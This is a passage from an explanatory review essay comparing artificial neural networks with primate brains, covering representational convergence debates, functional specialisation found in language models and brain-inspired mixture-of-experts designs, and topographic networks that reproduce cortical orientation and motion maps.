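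One explanation he offers is that networks pick up many brittle features, which help on the training pictures but fail when a picture changes slightly. Adversarial training discourages such features by training the network on pictures with tiny alterations designed to fool it. Mineault reports that Muzellec and Kar found adversarially trained networks easier to predict from brain activity. In the study by Linsley and colleagues, an adversarially trained network also agreed best with the picture regions that people marked. When Gokce and colleagues gave an ordinary convolutional network some adversarial training, its match with the monkey recordings improved. On three quite different measures, therefore, resisting small disturbances makes a network more like a primate.

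Chen and Bonner's finding of universal, brain-like dimensions seems to conflict with the geometry gap, but Mineault thinks both results are correct. On this account, Chen and Bonner's method mostly detects the few dimensions that vary a lot from picture to picture, and the extra dimensions in networks are minor.

He also describes work on how a visual code spreads its variance over dimensions. In mouse V1, Stringer and colleagues found in 2019 that the variance of the $N$th largest dimension falls roughly as

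$$\text{variance} \propto \frac{1}{N^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha \approx 1$$

The tenth dimension therefore has about a tenth of the variance of the first. Stringer and colleagues argue that this rate of decline is critical. If the variance fell more slowly, tiny changes in a picture could cause abrupt changes in the response. If it fell faster, the code could carry less information. A later study found a similar rate in macaque V1. Mineault takes this as a sign that brains and networks strike different balances between capacity and robustness.

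In most of these comparisons, an animal or person only has to look at a still picture. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* describes an experiment in which two macaques saw the same 1,320 images twice, once passively and once while telling objects apart. Their brain activity matched 38 networks less well during the task, although the researchers had expected a better match because the networks had learned to recognise objects. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) reports a related failure, in which an illusion shifted how primate brains encoded position but not how vision networks did. It attributes the difference to computations that depend on what the brain has just seen. Scores from passive viewing may therefore overstate how well networks match a brain in use.

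### One reality or many

Huh and colleagues proposed that capable systems converge because they all model the same reality. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) instead propose that a system's representations depend on its senses, body, goals, energy supply and surroundings, so two systems agree only to the extent that these constraints overlap. "Umwelt" is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it. For example, a bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers but cannot see red, which suits the way it lives.

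The two hypotheses disagree most clearly about why systems represent the world differently. If there is one best representation, a system that departs from it has either learned too little or picked up noise, and each system should make different errors. Bosch and colleagues argue that the differences are systematic and often useful. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor and people have three. People who learn to read develop an area of visual cortex that specialises in written words. Networks tend to recognise objects by texture, whereas people rely more on shape.

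The examples from other species are weaker evidence against convergence than they seem, because Huh and colleagues already accept that two systems can agree only as far as their data overlap, and a bee that sees ultraviolet light receives data that people don't. The networks' bias towards texture is harder for them to explain, because people and networks can use different information from the same photograph.

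An experiment with monkeys also fits the Umwelt view. Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, discusses monkeys that learned rules for sorting pictures and applied many of those rules to new pictures. They succeeded with rules such as living versus non-living but failed with categories that depend on human culture. In this they behaved more like networks trained only on images than like people. A monkey's brain is far more like a human brain than any network is, so the similarity here evidently depended on what each system had learned from rather than on how it was built.

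Bosch and colleagues explain the agreement among today's networks in the same way. People took the photographs, chose the subjects, named the categories and designed the architectures, some of which were designed with the visual cortex in mind. The networks therefore share a human Umwelt, and their similarity to human brains may be evidence only about that one cluster of systems. If this is right, convergence towards human cortex depends on human data, and a system that learned mainly from other data might diverge from human cortex.

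There is some evidence that the data matter in this way. Gokce and Schrimpf found that training on images of places improved the match with the brain less than training on general image collections did, and that training on handwritten digits barely improved it. In the experiment by Raugel and colleagues, satellite images and images of cells helped, but less than ordinary pictures. But both hypotheses predict these results. Even if there is one best representation, digits may show too little of the world for a network to find it.

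A better test would need rich, non-human data. Bosch and colleagues suggest looking at smell and echolocation, and asking which networks group with mice and which with people. If a large network trained on the echoes a bat hears matched recordings from bats better than recordings from people, and kept doing so as it grew, that would be good evidence for the Umwelt hypothesis. Without such predictions the hypothesis is hard to refute, because someone can always attribute agreement to shared constraints and differences to mismatched ones. Bosch and colleagues don't rule out some universal representations. They think all animals may represent solid obstacles, for instance, whichever sense detects them.

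The best recent evidence for universality comes from comparisons stricter than regression. Regression can stretch some dimensions and shrink others, whereas rotation preserves every distance. Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, reports work by Cheng and colleagues in which a rotation and a change of scale were enough to translate between the activity of different large language models. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* reports a similar result for people. It learns a separate code for each person's visual cortex from fMRI, then translates one person's code into another's by rotation, without matching responses to the same picture.

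There is good evidence that language models share a geometry with one another and that people share one with each other, but neither result shows that models share one with people. If vision networks and IT cortex had the same geometry, a rotation would map one onto the other, and each would predict the other equally well. Muzellec and Kar found that prediction works better in one direction than in the other.

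### Could the measurements be at fault?

Those who expect convergence can reply that the gap is partly due to the measurements. Brain recordings are noisy and few, and a simple linear mapping may miss what a network and a brain have in common. The eight datasets of Gokce and colleagues allow a rough check of each point.

Noise can't explain the whole gap, because the scores already include a correction for it. That correction is less reliable for noisier recordings. In the largest set of monkey recordings, the average noise ceiling was 0.98, since the animals saw each test picture 30 times. In one EEG set it was only 0.30. Dividing a weak correlation by such a low ceiling gives an unreliable result, so low scores on EEG are poor evidence that networks differ from the brain, much weaker than low scores on the monkey recordings.

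Scarce recordings are a more serious problem, because they make current scores understate how much networks and brains share. When Gokce and colleagues fitted the mapping with more pairs of pictures and brain responses, the score rose steadily for every dataset. For four of the six datasets they tested this way, the fitted curve eventually reached 1. The networks did not change, so their activity must already have contained the extra information, and earlier fits had used too little data to detect it.

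But a ceiling of 1 is a long extrapolation from the actual scores on those four datasets, which were between 0.25 and 0.46. The curves for the other two, the monkey set and a large fMRI set, levelled off at about 0.9 and 0.8. More importantly, scarce data would lower every network's score, so it doesn't obviously explain why the score stops rising as networks improve. It could put larger networks at a disadvantage because they have more units to fit, but Gokce and colleagues first compressed each network's activity to the same 30,000 dimensions.

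A better mapping also improves the match in some cases. Gokce and colleagues replaced the linear mapping with one that uses attention to combine information from different parts of the picture and shares most of its weights across subjects. The score on the monkey recordings rose from 0.80 to 0.85. Squaring these scores gives an increase from about 64% to 72% of the explainable variance. Other studies report about half for IT cortex, but the monkey recordings here also include V1 and V4. The average over six datasets barely changed, from 0.516 to 0.527, and the new mapping did worse on MEG and one of the EEG datasets.

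Researchers disagree about how flexible a mapping between a network and the brain should be. A flexible mapping is a good way to test whether the brain's information is present in a network, but a strict one is better for testing whether the two organise that information in the same way. Bosch and colleagues point out that a mapping with many adjustable weights can hide important differences, so a higher score from a more flexible mapping is not necessarily evidence of greater similarity. The claim that networks converge on the brain's representations is about organisation as well as content, so strict tests matter more for judging it.

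Another possibility is that networks need richer experience. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, argue that models which process video, sound and text together converge on brain-like representations. Predictions of brain activity from the internal states of seven such models ranked first in a public contest that uses unfamiliar material. This shows that these models do better than their rivals, but they may still fall well short of a full match with the brain. Zhang and colleagues also gave models seven specialised parts, each pretrained on the activity of a different network of brain regions. Accuracy rose in all fifteen combinations of model and test, by 6.42 percentage points on average. Because these parts are brain-like by design, their success suggests that brain organisation can be useful to a model, but it doesn't show that training would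 produce that organisation.

Gokce and colleagues trained a small vision transformer to classify pictures and predict recorded brain responses at the same time. Its average match with the brain rose from 0.529 to 0.535, and the gains usually carried over to recordings it had not been trained on. Its accuracy at classifying pictures fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Four other networks showed the same pattern. Ordinary training had therefore not found a similar solution that was more brain-like but slightly worse at the task. The loss of accuracy may only reflect the difficulty of training for two goals at once. But Merlin and Toneva found the opposite for language models, which improved when they learned to predict brain activity.

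Linsley and colleagues had more success when they trained networks to classify pictures using the regions that people had marked as important. The match with IT cortex improved significantly. The networks could evidently learn to process images more as primates do, but they had not done so from photographs and labels alone.

Several groups now hope that much more brain data will bring larger gains. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others have released or started building large models trained on human or mouse brain activity, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. Mineault and the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton are debating whether such models will explain the brain or only predict its activity, and whether an explanation must include the body. The models may well predict brain activity better than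 any vision network does. But because they are trained to match the brain, a close match would not be evidence that networks come to resemble it without such training.

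## How learning many tasks divides a network into specialised parts

Two systems can represent the world in similar ways but divide tasks among their parts differently. In people, the language network is a set of regions, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that responds strongly to sentences and very little to arithmetic or music. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) notes that damage to this network can cause severe language loss without impairing general reasoning. Hard problems of many kinds, including mathematics, engage the "multiple demand" network, and reasoning about what other people believe engages the theory of mind network.

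Researchers have long disagreed about how far this division goes. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) contrasts massive modularity, the view that the whole brain is a collection of modules, with the parallel distributed processing school, which saw no modules in it.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) argues that functional specialisation is a good candidate for a requirement of intelligence because it varies so little between people. Other features of the brain do vary. Some people process language mainly in the right hemisphere, with no apparent impairment, and children who lose a hemisphere to epilepsy surgery can develop nearly normal abilities. But people share most of their genes, which could make their brains alike whether or not intelligence requires it. Artificial networks share no genes with us, so they can help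 test whether intelligence requires specialisation.

### Why a network might divide

Tasks that share weights can interfere with each other during learning. Suppose a network takes one small training step on task A. The loss on task B then changes by roughly

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

Each $\nabla L$ lists the slopes of one task's loss with respect to all the weights, and the dot product multiplies the two tasks' slopes for each weight and sums the products. If a shared weight has a slope of 2 for task A and −3 for task B, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.01, a training step on A raises the loss on B by 0.06. If B doesn't depend on that weight, its slope is zero and changing the weight doesn't affect B's loss. Using separate units for conflicting tasks can therefore keep training on one from harming the other.

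Tasks can also interfere while the network is running. Han and colleagues give the example of predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel, which may require deduction, a guess at somebody's motives and some physics at once. If the same neurons carried all three kinds of information, their codes could get mixed up.

When tasks share a step, however, training favours using the same units for it. A program that adds two numbers needs the same addition as a written sum, so a second set of units for it would waste capacity. In the equation, the slopes for such a step have the same sign, and practice on one task improves the other. *Challenging the Classical View* describes networks that were trained only to recognise facial expressions but also learned to tell people apart, and networks trained only to tell people apart that also learned to recognise expressions. We should therefore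 expect a partial division, with separate units for conflicting tasks and common units for shared steps.

Brains can also save energy by specialising. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and it uses less when only a few neurons are active at a time. Keeping a separate set of neurons for each kind of task is one way to limit how many are active. Functional specialisation in the cortex might therefore come from the need to save energy and have nothing to do with how well the brain performs. The loss of an ordinary language model does not penalise active neurons, so specialisation there would need some other cause.

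The first evidence that learning many tasks divides a network into specialised parts came from small networks. In 2019 Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which have loops that carry activity forward in time, on 20 cognitive tasks. After training, some groups of units were active during only one task.

In 2022 Dobs and colleagues asked why the human brain processes faces and objects separately. According to *A tale of two lexica*, they trained two networks with the same architecture, one on faces and one on objects, and each did worse on the other's task than the network trained for it. Features that suit faces are evidently not ideal for objects. When a single network learned both tasks, it split into two distinct subnetworks without being instructed to. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) used networks trained on combinations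 of these tasks to study why people see faces in objects such as electrical sockets. They proposed that this is a side effect of the visual system being optimised for both tasks.

Dividing a network into separate parts doesn't always help. *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective* describes earlier work in which networks with separate pathways for what an object is and where it is had an advantage when a picture contained several objects. It then discusses whether the brain always separates visual attributes this way, and cites the face and object networks as a case where specialisation arose within a single pathway.

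### Forty-six tasks in six language models

Han and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models, and across a much wider range of abilities. They tested six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks in four domains. Each domain corresponds to a network in the human brain:

- Language (8 tasks), such as making a verb agree with its subject.
- Formal reasoning (20 tasks), which covers arithmetic, logic and computer code and corresponds to the multiple demand network.
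- Physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as whether an object will float.
- Social reasoning (9 tasks), such as how someone feels after winning a competition.

Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ in one detail, which changes the correct answer. One pair is 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Another swaps a hollow rubber duck for a heavy iron chain. The team used a task with a model only if the model got both problems right in at least 60% of pairs. Guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs.

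To find the neurons that mattered for each task, they used a method called attribution patching. Here a "neuron" is a unit in one of the ordinary layers that follow attention in a transformer. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original problem and record every neuron's activation just before the answer.
2. Do the same with the altered problem.
3. Use backpropagation to calculate how much a small change in each neuron would shift the model's preference between the two answers.
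4. Multiply that slope by the difference between the neuron's two activations.

As a formula, the score of neuron $i$ is

$$a_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{altered}}\right)\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the activation and $M$ is the model's preference for the original answer over the altered one. Take the sentence openings "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table". Suppose one neuron has an activation of 2 for the plural and 0.5 for the singular, with a slope of 0.4. Its score is 0.6. A second neuron might distinguish the two nouns more sharply, with activations of 4 and 1, but have a slope of only 0.01, because little of its signal reaches the choice between "are" and "is". Its score is 0.03. A neuron scores highly only if it registers the change and also affects the answer.

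A direct test would swap one neuron's activation at a time and rerun the model. Each model has between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons, so this would take more than a million runs for every pair of problems. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, but it assumes that each effect is proportional to the size of the change, which is only approximately true.

The team added up the scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, about 1,300 to 2,500 per task. They then measured the overlap between two tasks, $A$ and $B$, as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either:

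$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For sets of equal size, two tasks in the same domain therefore share about 23% of their top neurons, and two tasks in different domains about 6%. Two random sets of this size would share about 0.1%, so even tasks in different domains share far more top neurons than they would by chance. We would expect this if the tasks reuse some of the same steps.

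Mathematics and computer code overlapped more than mathematics and physical reasoning did. This result is informative because code looks much like language, yet in people it mainly engages the multiple demand network.

The scores only estimate a neuron's importance, so Han and colleagues also ran an ablation experiment. They disrupted the highest-scoring neurons for one task while the model worked on another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

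| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss within domain (points) | Accuracy loss in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

All six models showed the same pattern. In one demonstration, the team asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they switched off its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. Switching off its physics neurons instead left its sentences grammatical but led it to the wrong conclusions.

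### How strong the evidence is

The two headline averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and about two thirds of the within-domain pairs. Many of these pairs are closely related tasks, such as addition in digits and addition in words. If all four domains counted equally, the within-domain figures would be about 11% for overlap and 19 points for accuracy loss, and the contrast with other domains would still be large. The contrast is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in accuracy loss was not statistically significant (p = 0.074 when the social neurons were disrupted and p = 0.146 when those of other domains were).

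The ablation is also harsher than an injury. It replaces each neuron's activation with the one it would have had on the altered problem, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead set the neurons to zero in one of the models, it lost 6.2 points within formal reasoning and 0.7 points in other domains. Under the original method, the loss within formal reasoning was 32.9 points. The division therefore still appeared under the gentler method, but the model depended on these neurons much less than the 32.9-point loss suggests. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* cautions more generally that disabling one part at a time can mislead about what each part does, in brains as well as in artificial networks.

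The choice of the top 0.1% matters too. Han and colleagues tried other cut-offs in both analyses, testing overlap in all six models and ablation in one.

| Neurons included | Overlap within domain | Overlap across domains | Accuracy loss within domain (points) | Accuracy loss across domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
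| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

With the top 5% of neurons, tasks in different domains overlap nearly as much as tasks in the same domain. Han and colleagues point out that larger sets overlap more by chance, but random sets of 5% would overlap by only about 2.6%, so most of the increase must come from neurons that many kinds of task use. The models seem to have small groups of specialised neurons alongside many shared ones. The brain may not be very different, since neuroscientists also find a person's language network by picking out the places that respond most selectively.

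#### Shared words

Physical problems mention objects and materials, and social problems mention people and feelings. A model might therefore use the same neurons for problems of one type because their wording is similar, without any specialised reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this possibility in two ways.

They first ran the analysis on GPT-2, which has only 124 million weights. It did well on the language tasks but got only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs right, because it tended to give the same answer to both versions of a problem. Its neurons for language were separate from the rest, but those for the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another. So the problems alone don't automatically produce the four groups. This control is limited, though, because GPT-2 is hundreds of times smaller than the other models, and a model that can't do a task at all may have no task-critical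 neurons for the method to find.

For the other, more direct control, the team measured how similar the prompts were, using four methods that range from counting shared words to comparing the meanings of whole sentences. They sorted the tasks into four groups by each measure and scored how well the groups matched the four domains, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Groups based on neurons scored 0.78, while groups based on prompt similarity scored at most 0.39. Two tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. But this effect was much smaller after controlling for sentence meaning (coefficient 0.14) than after controlling for shared vocabulary (0.38), so similar content probably explains part of the overlap.

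These comparisons cover only the prompts, but attribution patching examined each model just before it answered. Some of the shared neurons may therefore help produce a particular kind of answer, such as numbers for arithmetic or word forms for grammar, rather than do a particular kind of reasoning.

#### Whose categories?

The four domains came from neuroscience, and the sorting program had to produce exactly four groups, so it could not have shown that the models divide more naturally into three or nine. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. For example, they assigned the task of judging whether an action is moral to the theory of mind network because of that network's known general function.

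The match is therefore good evidence that language models separate these four kinds of task, but weaker evidence that they divide up thought in general as the brain does. A stronger test would use tasks that seem alike but engage different brain networks, or seem different but engage the same one. The study has few such cases besides the grouping of code with mathematics.

The groups divide labour as cortical areas do, but they do not occupy separate physical regions. Neurons for all four domains are found together in the middle and later layers, and only the language neurons are also common in the early layers.

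#### Why the models divide

Han and colleagues conclude that saving energy is not necessary for specialisation, and their results support this well. They suggest that interference is enough to cause it, but they did not measure or vary interference. One way to test this would be to train otherwise identical models on mixtures of tasks that conflict to different degrees. If interference is the cause, the models whose tasks conflict more should end up more divided.

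The training data could also explain the particular groups, much as Bosch and colleagues suggest that human data explain the similarity between networks and human brains. Formal and social reasoning already tend to appear in fairly different texts, such as algebra textbooks and novels about marriage.

### Building the brain's division in

Some researchers have deliberately built a brain-like division into models. They usually start from a mixture of experts, an architecture in which parts of the network exist in several versions, called experts, and a small component, the router, selects which experts process each token. Engineers adopted it mainly for efficiency, since most of the network can stay idle at any moment.

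AlKhamissi and colleagues made four copies, called experts, of each layer in small pretrained language models and assigned one each to language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. They first trained the experts on 3,055 worked examples in which another AI model had labelled each sentence with the expert that should handle it. Then they trained a router to choose between the experts, and finally they trained the whole model on 939,000 examples without such labels.

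The assigned roles largely survived this last stage, although nothing enforced them. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced mathematics performance, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. The models also came to use the language expert mostly in their early layers. Nobody had built in this pattern, which resembles what Han and colleagues found in ordinary models.

Assigning roles to the experts had mixed effects on performance. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared each model with a version that had the same experts and training data but no assigned roles. With assigned roles, a model with a billion weights improved significantly, while a model with three billion improved significantly on only some tests. In the smallest model, with 135 million weights, the score on school mathematics problems rose from 3.0% to 3.9%, but the score on easy science questions fell from 63.0%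 to 56.0%. AlKhamissi and colleagues say their method would work with "any meaningful partition of expertise", such as technical fields. They did not test such a partition against the brain's, so the gains may come from having clear roles rather than from the brain's division in particular.

In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) used prompts or extra training to turn language models into experts in six domains, including numbers, space and social life. On average, each expert predicted activity in the brain region associated with its domain better than the other experts did. The effect was positive in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significant in 12. Control models that specialised in pirate English or the anatomy of zebra stripes showed no comparable effect. Prediction over the whole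 brain hardly changed, so studies that report only one overall score would miss this effect. Since a prompt was enough to produce it, the ordinary models must already have contained much of the relevant information.

#### Brain-MoE

Zhang and colleagues took their division directly from brain recordings. The seven specialised parts that they added to existing models, a system called Brain-MoE, are small experts, one for each network in a standard map of the human cortex. The original model stays frozen. At certain layers, the new experts add a correction to its output:

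$$h' = \text{base}(h) + 4\sum_{k=1}^{7} g_k\, B_k A_k h$$

Here $h$ is the activity that enters the layer and $\text{base}(h)$ is what the original model would produce. The matrix $A_k$ compresses the activity to four numbers, and $B_k$ expands them again. The weights $g_k$ add up to one and set how much each expert contributes. They depend partly on a prediction of how strongly each brain network would respond to the same input.

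To train the experts, Zhang and colleagues cut episodes of the sitcom *Friends* into eight-second clips and used fMRI recordings from four viewers to label each clip with the brain network it engaged most. One AI model wrote a question about each clip meant to require that network's abilities, and another checked the question. Each expert learned only from its own network's questions. The team then froze the $A_k$ matrices and trained the rest of the module on five public tests of sound, music and video understanding.

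Across three models and five tests, the gains on unseen questions averaged 6.42 percentage points and ranged from 0.56 to 11.98. They were largest where the original model had done worst. Experts that started from random values gained about 3.2 points on average, so roughly half of the improvement came from adding and training extra parts of any kind.

The other half may come from the training on *Friends* itself rather than from the brain's organisation, because the random experts also lacked that training. Practice with nearly any questions about video and sound might have helped. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and propose training experts on the same questions, divided into groups that don't come from the brain.

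The labels are also noisy. When the team split the four viewers into pairs and labelled the clips separately for each pair, the two sets of labels agreed on only 35% of clips, compared with 14% expected by chance. All four viewers agreed on about 6%. Although the experts helped, many questions must therefore have gone to an expert that other viewers would not have chosen.

Some evidence suggests that the brain's grouping itself matters. One model did better on the questions about *Friends* when it used the real map to send them to experts than when it used any of 20 random rearrangements. But in that comparison, the team tested the model on the same questions it had trained it on. On the public tests, the predicted brain responses usually added little.

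### Would a search find the same division?

An automated search keeps a design if it scores better than its rivals, so it would settle on the brain's division only if that division worked better than other ways of splitting the network. Neither AlKhamissi and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues have shown that it does on tests unrelated to the brain recordings. Their results give more reason to expect specialised parts of some kind than to expect the brain's particular division.

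Even that reason may be weak. The six models of Han and colleagues developed a fairly clear division through ordinary training, without any boundaries in the architecture, so explicit boundaries have less to add. A search could also select many copies of one general-purpose module, which *The Generalist Brain Module* describes as the main alternative to specialised experts in research on modular networks.

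Routers that learn on their own can divide the work among experts in other ways. *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* (2025) examined mixture-of-experts models that reason step by step and found experts associated with deliberation itself. Strengthening these experts improved reasoning across several scientific subjects. They seem a little like the multiple demand network, but the study did not compare them with brain recordings.

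Scoring could also bias a search towards human categories. Benchmarks tend to be divided into subjects such as mathematics, language and social reasoning. A search scored on all of them would favour changes that improve performance in one subject without harming it in another, and the resulting parts might follow the boundaries between the tests. They would then look brain-like partly because people chose tests that match their own abilities.

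The experiment Zhang and colleagues propose would help settle this, especially if it also included experts grouped by school subject. If the brain's grouping repeatedly did best on tests unrelated to brain recordings, there would be reason to expect a search to find it. If all the groupings did equally well, a search might still divide the network, but there would be no particular reason to expect the same divisions as in the brain.

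## Wiring costs and the emergence of cortical maps

The units of an ordinary neural network have no physical location, so the network can't have a cortical map until someone assigns them positions in a space. Han and colleagues identified a language model's grammar neurons, for example, but it would make no sense to ask whether those neurons are next to each other.

Researchers do this by assigning every unit a position, on a flat sheet or in a box, and adding a second term to the loss:

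$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{space}}$$

$L_{\text{space}}$ is large when connections are long or when neighbouring units respond differently, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly training penalises this. When $\alpha = 0$, the units' positions have no effect on training, so researchers can check whether maps appear only with the constraint.

### Two ways to penalise distance

The direct way is to charge for each connection by its length:

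$$L_{\text{space}} = \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|\, d_{ij}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection between units $i$ and $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. A weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the loss if the units are four steps apart, but only 0.5 if they are neighbours. A long connection therefore remains after training only if it helps the task enough to outweigh the larger penalty.

Most models of cortical maps use an indirect way, which penalises neighbours that respond differently. Lee and DiCarlo (2019), in *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography*, reasoned that the more alike two neurons respond, the closer together they should sit if the brain is to keep its wires short. The best-known version of the penalty comes from *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization* (Margalit, Lee and colleagues, 2024). It uses two numbers for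 every pair of units in a neighbourhood: the correlation $r$ between their responses to a batch of pictures, and the inverse distance $D = 1/(d+1)$. The loss is low if the two lists of numbers rise and fall together:

$$L_{\text{space}} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(r, D)$$

Suppose three units stand in a row, one step apart, so $D$ is 1/2 for neighbours and 1/3 for the two end units. Two vertical-edge detectors correlate at 0.9, a vertical and a horizontal detector at 0.1, and a diagonal detector at 0.5 with either a vertical or a horizontal one.

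| Units in order | $r$, first and second | $r$, second and third | $r$, first and third | Spatial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, horizontal, vertical | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Vertical, vertical, horizontal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Vertical, diagonal, horizontal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

The loss is lowest when the preferred angle turns steadily along the row, as it does across much of an orientation map. Training adjusts the units' weights but can't swap two units, because their positions are fixed. For example, the middle unit in the second row comes to prefer diagonals, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0. The task loss keeps the units from all becoming the same.

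### Face patches and orientation maps

Lee and DiCarlo scattered the units of one late layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional image classifier, at random over a sheet. They then trained the network to classify photographs, with a penalty on pairs of units whose similarity departed from a curve they had fitted to macaque IT cortex. The curve describes how the similarity of two neurons' responses falls with the distance between them. Units that preferred faces gathered in clusters, and the share of face units fell with distance from a cluster's centre about as it does in monkeys. Some of that match was built in because the curve came from IT cortex, though the curve contained nothing about faces.

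Margalit and colleagues replaced the fitted curve with the simpler correlation rule and applied that rule to every convolutional layer but the first. They also replaced object labels with a self-supervised task, in which the network learns to give similar codes to two altered versions of the same picture. They call the result a topographic deep artificial neural network (TDANN). They compared an early layer with macaque V1 and a later one with the human ventral temporal cortex, the counterpart of IT cortex.

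The early layer developed a smooth orientation map with pinwheels. Macaque V1 scores 0.68 on a measure of smoothness. Five trained networks scored between 0.64 and 0.83, and networks without the spatial term scored between 0.28 and 0.39. The early layer also had smooth maps for colour and for the fineness of stripes. In the later layer, units that preferred faces, bodies, places or written characters formed patches. The number and size of these patches did not differ significantly from those in eight people, but they were arranged differently. The network had one large patch for places with face patches on either side, an arrangement that people lack.

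The spatial term that produced the maps reduced the accuracy of a simple classifier reading the network's final layer from 48.5% to 43.9%. It also made the tuning of single units less like V1. About 45% of macaque V1 cells are sharply tuned to an angle, compared with 35% to 50% of units in networks without the term and 20% to 31% with it.

The maps depended on what the network learned as well as on the penalty. At the same value of $\alpha$, networks trained on object labels had pinwheels but no category patches, and networks trained on noise or simple patterns had only the V1-like maps.

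The spatial term made no difference to how well the network's representations matched the brain under ordinary regression, but the TDANN did clearly better when Margalit and colleagues matched each unit to a single voxel. It also used fewer dimensions. A measure of how many dimensions carry substantial variance was 27.8 for the later layer without the spatial term, 13.2 with it, and 16.7 for human ventral temporal cortex. Mineault's "geometry gap", the extra dimensions that networks have and brains seem to lack, may therefore arise partly because nothing in the networks' training pushes neighbouring units to respond alike.

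### Pinwheel density as a target

"Smooth" and "patchy" are loose descriptions, and many maps would fit them. Pinwheel density is stricter. If an area $A$ of cortex contains $N$ pinwheels, and $\Lambda$ is the typical distance between patches that prefer the same angle, then

$$\rho = \frac{N \Lambda^2}{A}$$

Dividing out the spacing makes it possible to compare species whose maps differ in scale. In 2010 Matthias Kaschube and colleagues reported in *Science* that $\rho$ is close to $\pi$, about 3.14, in distantly related mammals. Pinwheels are also widespread, and Jung, Almasi and colleagues (2022) reported them in a marsupial in *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial*. But rats have no orientation columns, so even a network that reproduced these maps perfectly would match only some mammals, not the neocortex in general.

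Margalit and colleagues give these densities:

| System | Pinwheel density $\rho$ |
|---|---|
| Macaque V1 | about 3.1 |
| TDANN | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| Same network without the spatial term | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Untrained network | 0 |
| Hand-crafted self-organising map | 3.7 to 4.5 |

The TDANN's density is roughly two thirds of the target. The last row shows an older kind of model, in which the researcher chooses the features and the program only arranges them on a grid. Its density is too high by about as much as the TDANN's is too low, yet none of its units had sharp orientation tuning, so density alone is a poor guide. Density also doesn't capture differences in scale. The TDANN's columns are about 3.5 millimetres apart, compared with 1 millimetre in the macaque, which Margalit and colleagues attribute partly to modelling the larger human cortex and partly to having too few units.

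#### Maps of motion

In *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to the middle temporal area (MT), a region of visual cortex that specialises in motion. They trained a convolutional network on short videos of people doing things, using the same spatial penalty apart from a factor of one half. In the layer they compared with MT, about 72% of units strongly preferred one direction of motion, against roughly 80% of neurons in macaque MT. Preferred directions changed smoothly across the sheet and rotated around pinwheels.

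A patch of 4 square millimetres had 24 pinwheels, or 6 per square millimetre, and Gu and colleagues compare this with a biological figure of 4.9. Nobody counted the 4.9. It comes from assuming that $\rho = \pi$ holds in MT and using a column spacing of 0.8 millimetres measured in owl monkeys:

$$\frac{\pi}{0.8^2} \approx 4.9$$

The assumption applies a rule from V1 orientation maps to direction maps in another area. The match is therefore weaker evidence than the V1 match, and it comes from a single small patch.

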